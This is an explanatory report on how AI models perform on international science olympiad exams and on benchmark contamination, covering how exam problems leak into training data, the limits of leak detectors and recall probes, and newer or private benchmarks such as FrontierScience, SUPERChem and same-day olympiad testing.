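A typical theory question in the International Biology Olympiad presents an experiment or a set of facts, followed by several statements to mark true or false. The 2015 answer key, for instance, is a grid with four letters for each question. In other questions, contestants match items or enter a number. A program can mark all of these answers, so a model gets no credit for its explanation, and a lucky guess scores the same as an answer based on knowledge.

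The best student at IBO 2023 scored 395.4 of the 453 points. Seven of the 14 recent models in ScienceArena did better, led by Gemini 3.1 Pro with 431 and Gemini 3.5 Flash with 430. Of the five older models that Zhao and colleagues tested, Gemini 2.5 Pro also beat the best student, with 404 points, and GPT-5 scored less than half a point below the student.

How much these results mean depends partly on when the questions became public. Students sat the exam in Al Ain, United Arab Emirates, in the summer of 2023. Royal Society Te Apārangi's *United in success at 34th International Biology Olympiad* (2023) reported New Zealand's medals on 12 July. ScienceArena lists an unconfirmed release date of August 2025 without explaining it. Zhao and colleagues say the five older models came out before the competition, but this cannot be true of GPT-5 or Gemini 2.5 Pro, both released in 2025.

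The uncertainty about when the papers became public matters little for the 14 recent models, because they all came out in December 2025 or later, after either possible date. It matters more for Gemini 2.5 Pro, whose stable version came out in June 2025. If the papers stayed private until August, its 404 points would be strong evidence that a model can beat the best student on unseen questions. If they were public earlier, the model may have learned from them.

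The models scored highest on biochemistry (91.4%) and molecular genetics (85.8%), and lowest on interpreting experimental data (64.3%). The last figure comes from only 14 marks, and there were 14 models, so the category may be a single question that nine models got right and five got wrong.

In one biology problem, an experiment removes nutrients from *Symbiodinium*, a single-celled alga, and contestants judge five statements about how its cells multiply and change form. Six strong models averaged 2.83 points out of 5, while tossing a coin for each statement would average 2.5. The models often noticed the changes in growth but misread which nutrients affected the proportions of the different forms. Some answers contained only four letters for the five statements, which may explain some of the lost points.

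In the second example, contestants match four hypotheses about how guppies choose mates to four experimental designs. Several models swapped two of the designs, confusing a control for male activity with a control for females' preference for one side of the tank. The problem requires keeping track of what each control is for, not just knowing facts about guppies.

The real contest tests experimental skill separately. In 2023, students also took practicals in biochemistry, bioinformatics, plant molecular biology, and ecology and animal behaviour, according to the University of Oslo's *Brilliant effort by this year's participants*. The score of 395.4 therefore excludes the practicals, which test experimental skill most directly.

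### What each format rewards

Gemini 3.1 Pro took all three theory exams below after they were held. An AI judge marked its physics and chemistry answers, and a program marked its biology answers.

| Exam | Best student | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| IPhO 2025 | 97.3% | 98.2% |
| IChO 2025 | 95.2% | 81.6% |
| IBO 2023 | 87.3% | 95.1% |

The model's raw scores in physics and biology are similar, but it beat the best student by one percentage point in physics and by eight in biology. Physics problems test whether a contestant can understand a situation correctly and keep that understanding consistent from the first part to the last. A wrong sign can lose a point out of 30 on one part and more on the next, although a sound method still earns partial credit. Partial credit is less dependable in chemistry, where a good account of a reaction may earn nothing if the final molecule is wrong.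 Astronomy requires long derivations, as physics does, and spatial reasoning like that used in stereochemistry. Its data exam also tests patience with large tables.

In biology, a contestant loses about one point out of 453 for a wrong statement, and the error usually doesn't affect the next question. This format favours contestants who know a great deal and work quickly. Students have about six hours for roughly 100 tasks with long introductions, so even the best probably lose points for lack of time. A model that answers each question in a separate call has no such limit, which may explain part of its eight-point lead.

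## Do public problems leak into training data, and how can anyone tell?

Gemini 3.1 Pro beat the best students in physics and biology, but it came out after both exams had become public, so it may have learned some of the answers in training rather than working them out. Most developers keep their training data private, so outside researchers have to look for indirect signs of contamination. They have found that some models reproduce benchmark questions word for word, but none of their methods can show that a problem was not in a model's training data.

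### How a problem can leak

The first way problems can leak is through the web text used in pre-training, the stage in which a model learns to predict how a passage continues. This stage produces a base model. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) documents a leak at this stage for GPQA, the multiple-choice science benchmark. Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base wrote out 34.6% of the questions with their options and correct answers. Base models from three other companies reproduced none.

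Developers then train the base model further on smaller sets of problems, often rewarding it for correct answers. Olympiad problems suit this stage because they are hard and come with official solutions. Leaks can happen here even when a developer tries to prevent them. In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) searched the published training data of the model Olmo 3. The data from this later stage contained at least 49.5% of the test questions in ZebraLogic, a set of logic puzzles on which the Olmo team had reported the model's score. The Olmo team has since fixed the error.

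Removing the original questions from training data doesn't remove every copy. *Silicon Bureaucracy and AI Test-Oriented Education* (2026) lists paraphrases, fragments of solutions, online discussions and synthetic data as other ways for an answer to reach a model. Olympiads produce many such copies, including the translations that IChO delegations make for their own students. In February 2026, seven months after IPhO 2025, Huang could not find the official solutions on the contest's website, but an unofficial olympiad site had them.

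Filters that look for matching words miss most reworded copies of a problem. Spiesberger and colleagues tested the published filters used for several models, including GPT-4, Claude Opus 4.5 and Olmo 3, on reworded programming problems. No single filter removed more than 6.5% of them.

Preparatory problems are a milder kind of leak. Under the usual IChO timetable, the set for July 2026 came out in January, before the release of 13 of the 14 models that ScienceArena tested on that exam. These problems don't contain the exam questions, but they introduce the unusual topics on the exam. Students study them too, so a model that has seen them has no unfair advantage, but its score is weaker evidence of how well it handles unfamiliar chemistry.

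The last route is the published research on which many IChO questions are based. For example, the rapamycin problem in the 2025 paper follows a synthesis that chemists published decades before the exam. A model trained on their article, or on a review or lecture that retells it, could give the answer without having been trained on the exam. Checking for the exam's wording would not reveal this, nor would checking whether the model is older than the exam.

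Whether this counts as contamination depends on the definition. Spiesberger and colleagues count a training text as a duplicate if learning it is enough to solve the test problem, so a paper describing the same reaction could qualify. A student who had read the paper would have the same advantage, but a language model is trained on more chemistry than almost any teenager has read.

Training on the relevant research does not always enable a model to solve a problem. Gemini 3.5 Flash got no points for the aldol question in the rapamycin problem, although the literature was available long before the model's release. Zhao and colleagues call a similar failure, on the trigonoliimine C question, "retrieval-adjacent" because the answer read like a real mechanism. Partial recall of the research may help a model write a convincing account even when it can't draw the right molecule.

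### Asking a model to recite the exam

Xu and colleagues checked the 2025 IChO paper for leaks in four ways before using it in ChemO. They first searched the web for distinctive passages and found them only in official IChO materials, which suggests that few people had reposted the English text by then. But a developer could have collected the exam from those official materials. The search would also have missed translations and paraphrases.

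The other three checks questioned the models directly:

- **Recall:** Xu and colleagues named a few details, such as compound i-Cy and intermediates A, B and C, and asked for the full problem.
- **Completion:** They supplied the beginning of a problem and compared the model's continuation with the original.
- **Solutions:** They asked for published solutions to the exam and where to find them.

The models replied with generic olympiad questions, continuations that differed in wording and numbers, and general study advice. Xu and colleagues therefore treat ChemO as unseen by these models, but acknowledge that the checks cannot guarantee it.

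A leaked exam could easily pass such checks, partly because randomness in a model's word choice can disrupt its recall of memorised text. In *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) trained small models on up to 3,162 copies of the test problems in MATH. They varied the temperature, a setting that controls how randomly a model chooses its next word. At temperature 0, where a model always picks the most likely word, heavily contaminated models solved nearly all the problems. At temperature 1, the score of models trained on 1,000 copies fell by a factor of 40, to the level of models that had not been trained on the test. Huang used temperature 1 for Gemini 3.1 Pro because it is the default and Google recommends it. A recall probe at that setting could miss even extreme contamination, at least in small models.

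A model may also have learned the solution from a translation or a forum post, and could then solve the problem without being able to reproduce the official text.

Xu and colleagues don't report trying the same probes on an older exam, such as the one from 2019, which has been public for years. If the models could not recite that exam either, their failure to recite the 2025 exam would be weak evidence that it was absent from their training data.

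A failed probe can lower the chance that a model trained on an exam only slightly. Suppose, for illustration, that this chance starts at 50% and that a model trained on the exam will recite it one time in five. After a failed probe, the chance is still 0.4 / (0.4 + 0.5), or 44%.

A successful probe is much stronger evidence. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* describes a probe in which a base model sees five solved examples and a new question, and is allowed to keep writing after it answers. ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base then wrote out other questions from the same benchmark that were not in its input. It reproduced 96.3% of the problems in HumanEval, a set of programming tasks, with their official solutions. In one, it kept the misspelling "examble".

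Even an exact match doesn't prove that a model saw the question in training. On WinoGrande, which consists of pairs of nearly identical sentences, all four base models appeared to leak 13 to 14% of the questions, but a model that has just read one sentence of a pair can often produce the other without having seen it before. The test also requires a base model, and Google, OpenAI and Anthropic don't release the base versions of their leading models.

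### Looking for traces in a model's predictions

Huang and colleagues used a subtler test on OlympicArena in 2024. They asked a model to predict the next few words at several points in each problem. If a problem began "Draw the structures of", for instance, a model that continued with "i-Cy, A, and B" would probably have seen it before. The test flagged a problem only if every prediction was correct.

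The leakage test flagged 43 problems for the base model of Qwen1.5-32B-Chat, or about 0.4% of the benchmark's 11,163. The related chat models still got most of the flagged problems wrong, so having seen a problem didn't guarantee a correct answer. Huang and colleagues concluded that leakage was minimal.

That conclusion covers only one kind of leak. *Benchmarking Benchmark Leakage in Large Language Models* (2024), which introduced the test, warns that it detects only problems that a model saw in their original format and wording. It would miss a model trained on a translation, or on the solution without the question. Huang and colleagues also could not run the test on GPT-4o, their highest-scoring model, because they lacked access to the base or text-only version they needed.

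Other detectors measure a model's confidence, on the assumption that it predicts text more confidently if that text was in its training data. In *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) tested ten detectors on deliberately contaminated models. They trained each model on half the questions in six benchmarks, including GPQA and OlympiadBench, and on worked answers from a stronger model. A detector's score is the chance that it ranks a random leaked question above a random unseen one, so 50% is no better than guessing.

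The best detector scored 89% at first. Its score fell to 80% after the team gave the model some reinforcement learning (training that rewards correct answers) on unrelated problems. Several other detectors started at around 75% and fell close to 50% with longer training. The model had become more confident on the unseen questions too, which hid the difference between them and the leaked ones. Its benchmark scores stayed high, so it had not forgotten the leaked questions.

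Wang, Li and colleagues attribute most of this effect to clipping, a common safeguard that limits how much one answer can change the model. Reinforcement learning lowered one detector's score by 14 points with clipping but only 2 points without it.

The detectors did even worse when the leak came at the end of training. The team gave models that could already reason well a final round of training on benchmark questions, and nearly all the detectors then scored around 50%. A developer could raise a model's scores this way, deliberately or by accident, and leave almost no trace.

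### Changing the problem or the year

A researcher can test for leakage by changing a problem and seeing whether the model still solves it. In part 5 of the 2019 water problem, a cell that needs 1.9 V has an efficiency of 1.229 / 1.9, or 65%. If the voltage is changed to 2.0 V, the answer is 61%. A model that has memorised only the official answer will still give 65%, but one that has learned the official method will divide by the new voltage and pass.

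Zhao and colleagues ran a small test of this kind for ScienceArena, with 72 trials across three models. The model gave the correct answer to the changed problem in 69 trials and never gave the old answer. The models also failed to produce any answers without the question. This is good evidence that they had not simply memorised final answers, but Zhao and colleagues note that it doesn't rule out exposure in training.

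*ABench-Physics* (2025) builds the idea into the benchmark, with 100 physics problems whose numbers a program can change for every test. This is harder in chemistry. The aldol question has no number to change, so a researcher would have to choose a different molecule and have a chemist work out the new product.

A model may also do worse on reworded questions for reasons unrelated to memory. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) tests six models on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam that covers dozens of school and university subjects. Rewording the questions lowered the models' accuracy by an average of 7.0 percentage points. The biggest drops, of 19.8 points each, were in law and ethics, although the study found the most contamination in science and technology. Some subjects may depend more on exact wording.

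The same study shows how much estimates of contamination can depend on the method. One test flagged 13.8% of the MMLU questions as contaminated, and 18.1% of those in science and technology. Another found signs of memorisation for 72.5% of all questions.

Comparing a model's scores on old and new exams is a way to test for leaks without altering the questions. If leaks matter, the model should do better on exams that were public before its training. But the exams also differ in other ways. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 50.4% on the physics part of OlympiadBench, which has been public since 2024, and 33.4% on a newer olympiad collection that the *Physics-R1* team had screened for leaks. *Physics-R1* attributes the gap partly to the screening and partly to harder questions, but the effects of the two can't be separated using these scores. Difficulty probably explains much of the gap, because OlympiadBench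 consists largely of college-entrance problems.

### Why dates do not settle it

Using only exams held after a model's knowledge cutoff is a simple safeguard against contamination, but it can fail. Gemini 3.1 Pro has a knowledge cutoff of January 2025, so by the cutoff alone it could not have seen the IPhO theory exam of 21 July 2025. However, Google released the model on 19 February 2026, almost seven months after the exam.

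Huang, who got perfect scores on that exam with a system built on the model, thinks this is too optimistic. A knowledge cutoff usually refers to the pre-training data. Pre-training is expensive, so developers often build several models on the same base model and give each newer problems in later training. They can add an exam from July 2025 at that stage without changing the official cutoff. Google had seven months to do so, although there is no evidence that it did.

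The release date is a safer guide, because a model released before an exam cannot have trained on it unless the developer has updated the model since. A model with web search could still look up the solutions during the test, so Huang turned search off.

Of the 19 models in ScienceArena's results, Zhao and colleagues identify only one that passes a strict date test on any of the exams. That model, the stable version of Gemini 2.5 Pro, came out on 17 June 2025, before the IChO theory exam on 10 July and the IPhO theory exam on 21 July. Medallists graded its answers at 36.71 out of 60 in chemistry and 24.1 out of 30 in physics, both just above ScienceArena's gold references.

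These two scores are the least likely in ScienceArena to be inflated by leaks. Published research could still have helped, since Gemini 2.5 Pro's training data could have included accounts of the rapamycin synthesis from long before the exam.

Zhao and colleagues do not count the 14 recent models' results on the 2026 exams as clean, although all 14 belong to families released by May 2026 and the exams took place in July. They reached the models through online services and could not establish which version each service was running or when that version became available. A company could have updated a model after the exam without changing its name. A leak still seems much less likely than for the 2025 exams.

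### How much leakage raises scores

No one has measured the effect of leaking an IChO paper. The closest evidence comes from models that Wang, Li and colleagues contaminated on purpose. The first two in the table below were ordinary chat models, which the team taught to reason using training data with or without leaked questions. The other four could already reason, and the team trained them on the leaked questions as a final step.

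| Model | GPQA, clean → leaked | OlympiadBench, clean → leaked | Average gain on six benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 40.3% → 49.6% | 44.4% → 53.8% | 8.8 points |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 39.2% → 42.8% | 40.7% → 46.1% | 7.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 43.9% → 53.2% | 52.1% → 61.8% | 11.8 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 48.7% → 50.9% | 55.7% → 58.8% | 2.7 |
| OpenThinker3-7B | 41.7% → 47.6% | 50.8% → 52.7% | 4.8 |
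| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 56.7% → 62.8% | 59.9% → 66.4% | 9.4 |

On the two benchmarks with science questions, leaks raised scores by 2 to 10 percentage points. The gain seems to have depended on the worked answers. When the team instead leaked the questions through reinforcement learning, so that the model saw only whether its own answers were right, it scored about the same as after clean training.

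A gain of 9 percentage points would add 5.4 points on the 60-point IChO theory paper. Eight of the 14 recent models in ScienceArena reached ScienceArena's gold reference on the 2025 paper, four of them by less than 5.4 points, so leakage on this scale could change a model's medal. The comparison is rough, because the contaminated models were far smaller than the leading ones, and a model that already solves most of a paper has less to gain.

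*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* gives a model no credit for any question the model can recite. This lowers ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base's average across 20 benchmarks from 85.2 to 68.6 and moves it from first to last among the four base models. The averages for the DeepSeek and Tencent models fall by only 1.5 and 1.3 points. ERNIE's drop probably overstates how much it gained from memorizing questions, since it might have solved some of them anyway.

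Reworded copies of benchmark questions can also raise scores. Spiesberger and colleagues estimate that such copies make up about 4 in every 10,000 items in training data. Training models on them at that rate raised scores on MuSR, a reasoning benchmark, by 10 to 11 points. The gain appeared on questions the team had not copied, so the models had learned how to answer that kind of question. The skill mostly didn't carry over to related benchmarks, although the MuSR comparison was weak because the model scored close to chance on the other test.

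If science exams work the same way, training on fifty years of old IChO papers could raise a model's score on a new paper without making it much better at other chemistry. Students also practise on old papers, which isn't considered cheating, but a high score would then partly reflect exam technique for both students and models.

In Schaeffer and colleagues' small models, by contrast, up to 10 copies of the MATH test in the training data had little effect on the share of problems solved, while about 100 copies raised scores to near the maximum. When the team reworded the problems or changed their numbers, scores fell back to almost zero, because the models had memorised the text and had not learned a method for solving the problems.

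Model size and training probably explain much of the difference. Schaeffer and colleagues used models with at most 344 million parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model, and included plain copies of the problems in pre-training. Spiesberger and colleagues used models about twenty times larger and trained them on worked reasoning. Leading models are larger still and train heavily on reasoning, so they may be more likely to learn methods from leaked problems. This is harder to detect, because a model that has learned the method can also solve the problem when its numbers are changed.

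### Why scores rose in 2026

ScienceArena offers a natural comparison. All 14 recent models came out after the 2025 exams and before the 2026 ones, at least by the dates of their families. If leaks had raised their scores much, the models should have done worse on the new papers. Instead, all 14 did better in both subjects:

| Model | Input in 2026 | IPhO 2025 → 2026 (of 30) | IChO 2025 → 2026 (of 60) |
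|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | Page images | 25.20 → 28.00 | 44.74 → 50.35 |
| Seed 2.0 Pro | Page images | 18.92 → 20.75 | 37.14 → 40.50 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Page images | 29.45 → 29.75 | 48.95 → 54.18 |
| GPT-5.4 | Page images | 20.94 → 21.95 | 31.70 → 31.87 |
| Qwen3.6-Plus | Page images | 22.87 → 27.25 | 36.22 → 45.12 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Page images | 22.29 → 26.05 | 44.49 → 45.99 |
| GPT-5.5 | Page images | 22.08 → 29.75 | 35.77 → about 55.1 |
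| Gemini 3.5 Flash | Page images | 26.41 → 29.75 | 47.98 → 54.91 |
| GLM-5.1 | Text only | 26.11 → 29.75 | 38.82 → 48.54 |
| MiniMax M2.7 | Text only | 19.64 → 27.00 | 26.06 → 27.51 |
| MiMo V2.5 Pro | Text only | 18.97 → 22.80 | 28.94 → 29.83 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | Text only | 25.10 → 29.75 | 35.82 → 48.98 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | Text only | 20.53 → 27.75 | 38.33 → 49.46 |
| Qwen3.7-Max | Text only | 26.52 → 29.75 | 41.28 → 46.68 |

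GPT-5.5's 2026 chemistry score can be calculated from its average across four exams. On average, models gained 3.9 points in physics and 6.6 in chemistry. Scores vary from run to run, but chance is very unlikely to produce 28 increases out of 28.

Zhao and colleagues changed the test between the two years, so the result doesn't show that the 2025 scores are free of leakage. Every model worked from text alone on the 2025 exams, but on the 2026 exams eight models received page images and the other six received new descriptions.

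Access to the images doesn't seem to be the main reason for the increase. The text-only models gained 5.0 points in physics and 7.0 in chemistry, while the models with images gained 3.1 and 6.4. The new descriptions may have been clearer than the old ones, although the model that wrote them had not seen the official answers.

The marking also changed for 2026, when Zhao and colleagues used a new version of their automatic system. Gemini 3.5 Flash was the only judge, and it was given the original pages, including the official solutions where available. They describe this version as stricter about what counts as a valid set of marks, but that doesn't mean it gives fewer points. Medallists checked the older system against answers to the 2025 exams, but nobody has checked the new one this way. A slightly more generous judge could account for part of the increase.

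The 2026 exams may also have been easier for models. The best student's theory score at the IChO was almost the same in both years, 57.1 in 2025 and 56.15 in 2026, so the chemistry exam was probably not much easier for the strongest students. But an exam with fewer questions about molecular structure could be easier for models without being easier for students. If easier exams added 10 points to a model's 2026 score and leaks had added 4 points to its 2025 score, the model would still score 6 points higher in 2026.

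Testing Gemini 2.5 Pro on the 2026 papers would help separate these effects. Its stable release is older than all four exams, so leaks should not affect its scores in either year. With the same input and marking for both years, any rise in its scores would show how much easier the new papers are for a model. If the newer models' scores rose clearly less than Gemini 2.5 Pro's, leaks would be a likely reason, unless the newer models had already reached the top of the scale.

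## Do new or secret problems solve the leakage problem?

To get questions that models have not seen, benchmark developers can write new problems, test models on each official exam as soon as students have taken it, or keep their questions private. All three methods reduce leakage, but new problems usually come without human scores, a single exam is too short to tell good models apart, and outsiders can't check results on private questions.

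### OpenAI's new olympiad problems

FrontierScience, which OpenAI released on 16 December 2025, includes a set of olympiad-style questions that no olympiad has used. Forty-two former medallists and national team coaches wrote them. Between them, they had won 108 medals in chemistry, physics and astronomy contests, 45 of them gold. The paper lists no biology olympiad among these contests, although some of the questions are about biology.

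The writers could take ideas from existing problems but had to change or combine them in non-obvious ways. They tried their drafts on OpenAI's internal models and had to change any question that a model answered correctly. At least one other expert then checked the question, answer and worked solution. If the writer and reviewer could not agree, the team dropped the question. More than 500 questions remained. OpenAI published 100 of them and kept the rest private to check later whether the published ones had leaked.

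At launch, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 77% and Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored 76%, averaged over 20 attempts at the 100 published questions. Both models existed before the questions were public, so Google could not have trained on the published set. But OpenAI had the questions before publication, and outsiders have to trust that it kept them out of its training data.

### From furfural to five structures

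The sample chemistry question in OpenAI's *Evaluating AI’s ability to perform scientific research tasks* (2025) asks for the structures of five compounds, B1 to B5. It describes how each one leads to the next and gives clues about their formulas and masses.

B1 is an aromatic ring of five atoms with one group attached. Its molar mass is 96.08 g/mol, and it forms when sugars such as xylose lose water. Removing three molecules of water from xylose (C₅H₁₀O₅) leaves C₅H₄O₂, which has the right mass. B1 is therefore furfural, a ring of four carbons and one oxygen with an aldehyde group (CHO) attached.

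B2 has the formula C₄H₂Br₂O₃, so one carbon has gone. According to the question, the two bromines are on the same side of a carbon–carbon double bond. The remaining atoms make an aldehyde group at one end and an acid group (COOH) at the other.

B3 is a salt with two potassium ions, one hydrogen and a molar mass of 269.27. The reagent suggests that nitro groups (NO₂) have replaced the bromines. Subtracting the potassium and three nitro groups gives

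269.27 − 78.20 − 3 × 46.01 = 53.04

which is the mass of C₃HO. B3 therefore has three carbons. One is in the aldehyde group, which holds the only hydrogen, and the other two carry the three nitro groups.

B4 has two carbons, no hydrogen and a molar mass of 300. If the rest of the molecule consists of nitro groups, their number is

(300 − 2 × 12) / 46 = 6

so B4 is hexanitroethane, with three nitro groups on each carbon. It decomposes by losing N₂O₄, the equivalent of two nitro groups. This leaves B5, tetranitroethene, whose two carbons share a double bond.

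The chain loses one carbon at each step from B1 to B4, which gives a solver a useful check. But the clues also let a solver skip some of the chemistry, since someone who got stuck on B2 and B3 could still work out B4 from its mass. Although the question is new, a model may know the reactions from published research on these compounds, as with the rapamycin problem.

### What short answers leave out

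OpenAI's GPT-5 marks each answer by comparing it with the key. A model that gets four of the five structures right would normally score zero, whereas an IChO marker would give points for each structure. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that short answers are easier to verify but limit the kinds of questions that can be set. Their guidelines call for a single number or formula in physics and chemistry, though the furfural question fits this rule only loosely.

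All the questions are text only, so a wrong answer can't come from misreading a figure, but the test also omits the graphs and molecular drawings that make up much of a real theory paper. No people have taken the test under controlled conditions, so nobody knows whether 77% is better or worse than a gold medallist would score.

### How discarding questions changes the scores

Dropping the questions that OpenAI's models solved puts those models at a disadvantage. Suppose, for illustration, that writers draft 1,000 questions and that models A and B each solve 700 of them:

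| Who solves the question | Drafts | Left after removing all that A solves |
|---|---|---|
| Both models | 600 | 0 |
| Only A | 100 | 0 |
| Only B | 100 | 100 |
| Neither | 200 | 200 |

The two models are equally good, but A now scores 0% and B scores 33%.

The effect on FrontierScience must be much milder, because GPT-5.2 solved most of the questions that survived. Writers also revised many questions instead of discarding them, and a model that fails a question once may solve it on the next attempt. Wang and colleagues still expect some bias against OpenAI's models, so GPT-5.2's real lead over Gemini 3 Pro may be larger than one point. But GPT-5.2 ran at a higher reasoning setting than the other models. With less reasoning it scored as low as 67.5%, so the setting can change a model's score by far more than the gap between the two models.

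This kind of filter also tends to keep questions with wrong answers in the key. Suppose 5 of 100 drafts have a wrong key and a model correctly solves 60 of the other 95. Its correct answers to the five faulty questions don't match the key, so the writers keep them along with the 35 it got wrong. The share of faulty questions rises from 5% to 12.5%. FrontierScience had reviewers to catch such errors, which Ansari and colleagues found to be common in physics benchmarks.

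### How little 100 questions can separate

Even if every question is sound, another 100 questions of the same kind would give a somewhat different score. The standard error measures the typical size of this difference. For a model that scores 77% on 100 questions, it is

√(0.77 × 0.23 / 100) = 0.042

or about 4 percentage points. A range of two standard errors on either side runs from 69% to 85%.

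This calculation assumes that the model always solves some questions and never solves the others, in which case repeating the test doesn't help. Real models solve some questions only part of the time. Suppose a model always solves 60 questions, solves 34 half the time and never solves the other 6. Its average is still 77%. The standard error is 4.2 points for a single attempt and 3.1 points for the average of 20 attempts, but even unlimited attempts would not bring it below 3.0. The remaining error comes from the choice of questions, and only more questions can reduce it.

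When two models take the same test, the gap between their scores depends only on the questions that one gets right and the other gets wrong. Suppose GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro disagree on 15 of the 100 questions. If GPT-5.2 leads by one point, it got eight of these right and Gemini got the other seven, the closest possible split. The table below shows how large a lead must be before chance becomes an unlikely explanation, if the models disagree on 15% of the questions.

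| Questions | Standard error of a 77% score | Lead needed between two models |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 4.2 points | 7.6 points |
| 500 | 1.9 | 3.4 |
| 2,000 | 0.9 | 1.7 |
| 6,000 | 0.5 | 1.0 |

OpenAI's 42 experts produced just over 500 questions. Confirming a one-point lead would take about twelve times as many, and each would need a writer, a worked solution and a reviewer.

### Exams that were never published

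SUPERChem, a chemistry benchmark from December 2025, avoids some of this writing by using exams that were never public. Peking University reports that nearly 100 of its faculty members and students, including medallists from the international and Chinese chemistry olympiads, took questions from these exams and adapted others from scientific papers, for a total of 500. The questions cover structures, reactions, calculations and experimental design, and each went through three stages of review.

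Non-public exams are safer than published ones, but students have sat them and may have shared the questions. A problem adapted from a published paper has the same weakness as an olympiad problem based on one.

Unlike FrontierScience, SUPERChem has both a version with images and a text-only version. Images helped Gemini 2.5 Pro but tended to distract weaker models such as GPT-4o. SUPERChem also checks reasoning with a measure called Reasoning Path Fidelity, which compares a model's written reasoning with the key steps marked in each question's detailed solution. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro did well on both accuracy and fidelity. DeepSeek-V3.1-Think reached similar accuracy with lower fidelity, which the university takes as a sign that it relies on shortcuts.

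That may be right, but a model could also score low because it used a valid method that the solution doesn't mention or skipped obvious steps. A model that remembers only the final answer should get low fidelity, but one that has learned the full solution could score high, so a high score doesn't rule out a leak. The first step at which models go wrong is more informative. They most often failed at predicting the structures of products, explaining mechanisms and relating a molecule's structure to its activity, much as they do on olympiad papers.

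The university also tested 174 undergraduates. Second-year chemistry majors averaged 40.3% without books, and GPT-5, the best model, scored 38.5%. The university concludes that models rival these students but have not yet surpassed trained human expertise. With 500 questions, the standard error of GPT-5's score is about 2.2 points, so the 1.8-point gap is too small to show whether the students or the model did better.

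### Testing on the day of the exam

The International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) has gone furthest in letting companies test their models on each year's new problems. Contestants write proofs for six problems worth seven points each. In 2025, IMO graders marked the solutions of Google DeepMind's model, and Dawn (2025) quotes IMO president Gregor Dolinar confirming a gold-medal score of 35 out of 42. OpenAI announced the same score for its own model.

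The 2026 IMO took place in Shanghai in July. According to AFP's *AI catches up with humans to score 100pc at top maths contest* (2026), companies received the problems only after the students had taken the exam and had to submit their answers within a time limit. Huawei said its system Celia had scored full marks, and Xiaohongshu, the Chinese social media company also known as RedNote, said the same of its model dots-note-3.0. Xiaohongshu said the rules banned human help and IMO organisers graded the answers. Seven of the 666 students got full marks.

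This arrangement leaves little time for a leak, and the people who mark the models' answers know the exam well. But the perfect scores come from the companies' own statements. The IMO's news page (2026) reported the closing ceremony on 20 July but did not announce any AI results.

Organisers also see only the answers. In 2025, Dolinar said the IMO could not validate the companies' methods or how much computing power they had used, according to Scientific American's *AI Took on the Math Olympiad*. Some systems generate many solutions and submit the one they rate highest. The article compares this to several students working separately and then choosing one solution to hand in.

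The word "official" can also mean different things. A blog post, *IMO 2025* (2025), argues that having one or two graders check a solution is not the same as putting it through the marking process that all the officials endorse. It calls for an arbiter outside the AI companies to set public rules. *A brief perspective from an IMO coordinator* notes that the IMO publishes a student's mark even if it is zero. If companies can withhold bad results, the announced scores will make AI models look better than they are.

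A single exam also has very few problems, and the seven points between gold in 2025 and a perfect score in 2026 are worth just one. Epoch AI's *We didn’t learn much from the IMO* argues that the 2025 result showed little about progress, because the five solved problems were no harder than ones AI systems could already solve, while the sixth was far harder than any they had solved. An exam with more problems of medium difficulty would have shown more. Deedy Das, an investor, gave the 2026 problems to four leading models and said that all of them scored a perfect 42, according to AFP. If so, the new exam was too easy to rank them.

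### Have the science olympiads done the same?

An AI system has apparently taken part formally in the International Physics Olympiad (IPhO). Qianlong's *华为小艺在国际物理奥赛 IPhO 2026高分超出理论金牌线，展现硬核物理推理实力* (2026), a promotional article about Huawei's Celia, reports that the system did so in 2026 and scored 28.6 out of 30 on the theory paper. It quotes an IPhO Secretariat statement calling this the first time that generative AI models had successfully taken part in the theory competition.

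The article says that Celia was subject to official marking standards, but not who applied them, when Huawei received the problems, or whether other companies entered. Qianlong, a Beijing news site, republished the text from another outlet with a notice telling readers who doubt the facts to check them with those involved. The quoted statement makes some cooperation with the organisers likely, but the score needs confirmation from the IPhO. Celia's score is slightly below the best ScienceArena scores on the same exam paper, but an AI judge gave those, so the comparison doesn't show that Celia did worse.

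There is no sign of a similar arrangement in chemistry. In the protocol published by the IChO, the agenda for the 2026 scientific committee's final session covers contestants' scores, appeals, exam statistics and medal lines, but not AI entries. Organisers could have marked some AI entries separately, but there is no record of it.

Testing models on new olympiad problems would be harder in chemistry than in mathematics. Someone would have to decide how a model should submit a molecular structure and whether it may use chemists' drawing software. Markers are also busy during the contest grading several hundred students' papers.

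Outside researchers can test models as soon as the exam papers appear. On its *Olympiad Problems* page, IChO 2026 promised to release the exams, solutions and translations once the contest ended in mid-July. Developers can download them then too, so the model must be fixed beforehand, which is hard to confirm for an online service. With an open-weight model, a researcher could download a copy before the exam and test it at any time afterwards, since the file cannot change.

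The International Olympiad in Artificial Intelligence (IOAI), a student contest about AI, has a more formal arrangement. Its *AI Model Track* invited companies to a separate competition alongside the students' one in Astana in August 2026. The organisers would evaluate and rank the models. Each organisation could enter up to three models, one of which could be internal, and all entries would appear on one leaderboard (IOAI, 2026), which should make it harder to hide a bad result. The first entry was free and each additional one cost €25,000, though sponsors could enter two models free. The organisers therefore had a financial interest in attracting the companies they were judging.

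### Keeping the questions private

Problems can stay useful for years if they are kept private, but they can leak from the day they are published online. Some developers may never use them and others may collect them within days, so there is no fixed period after publication when they are safe. If a newer model scores well above 77% on FrontierScience's public questions, readers can't tell from the score alone how much of the gain comes from leakage.

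OpenAI kept more than 400 questions private to check for leakage. If a model does much better on the public questions than on the private ones, leakage is a possible reason. But neither OpenAI's launch post nor the main text of Wang and colleagues' paper gives scores on the private questions, so outsiders have no baseline for this comparison.

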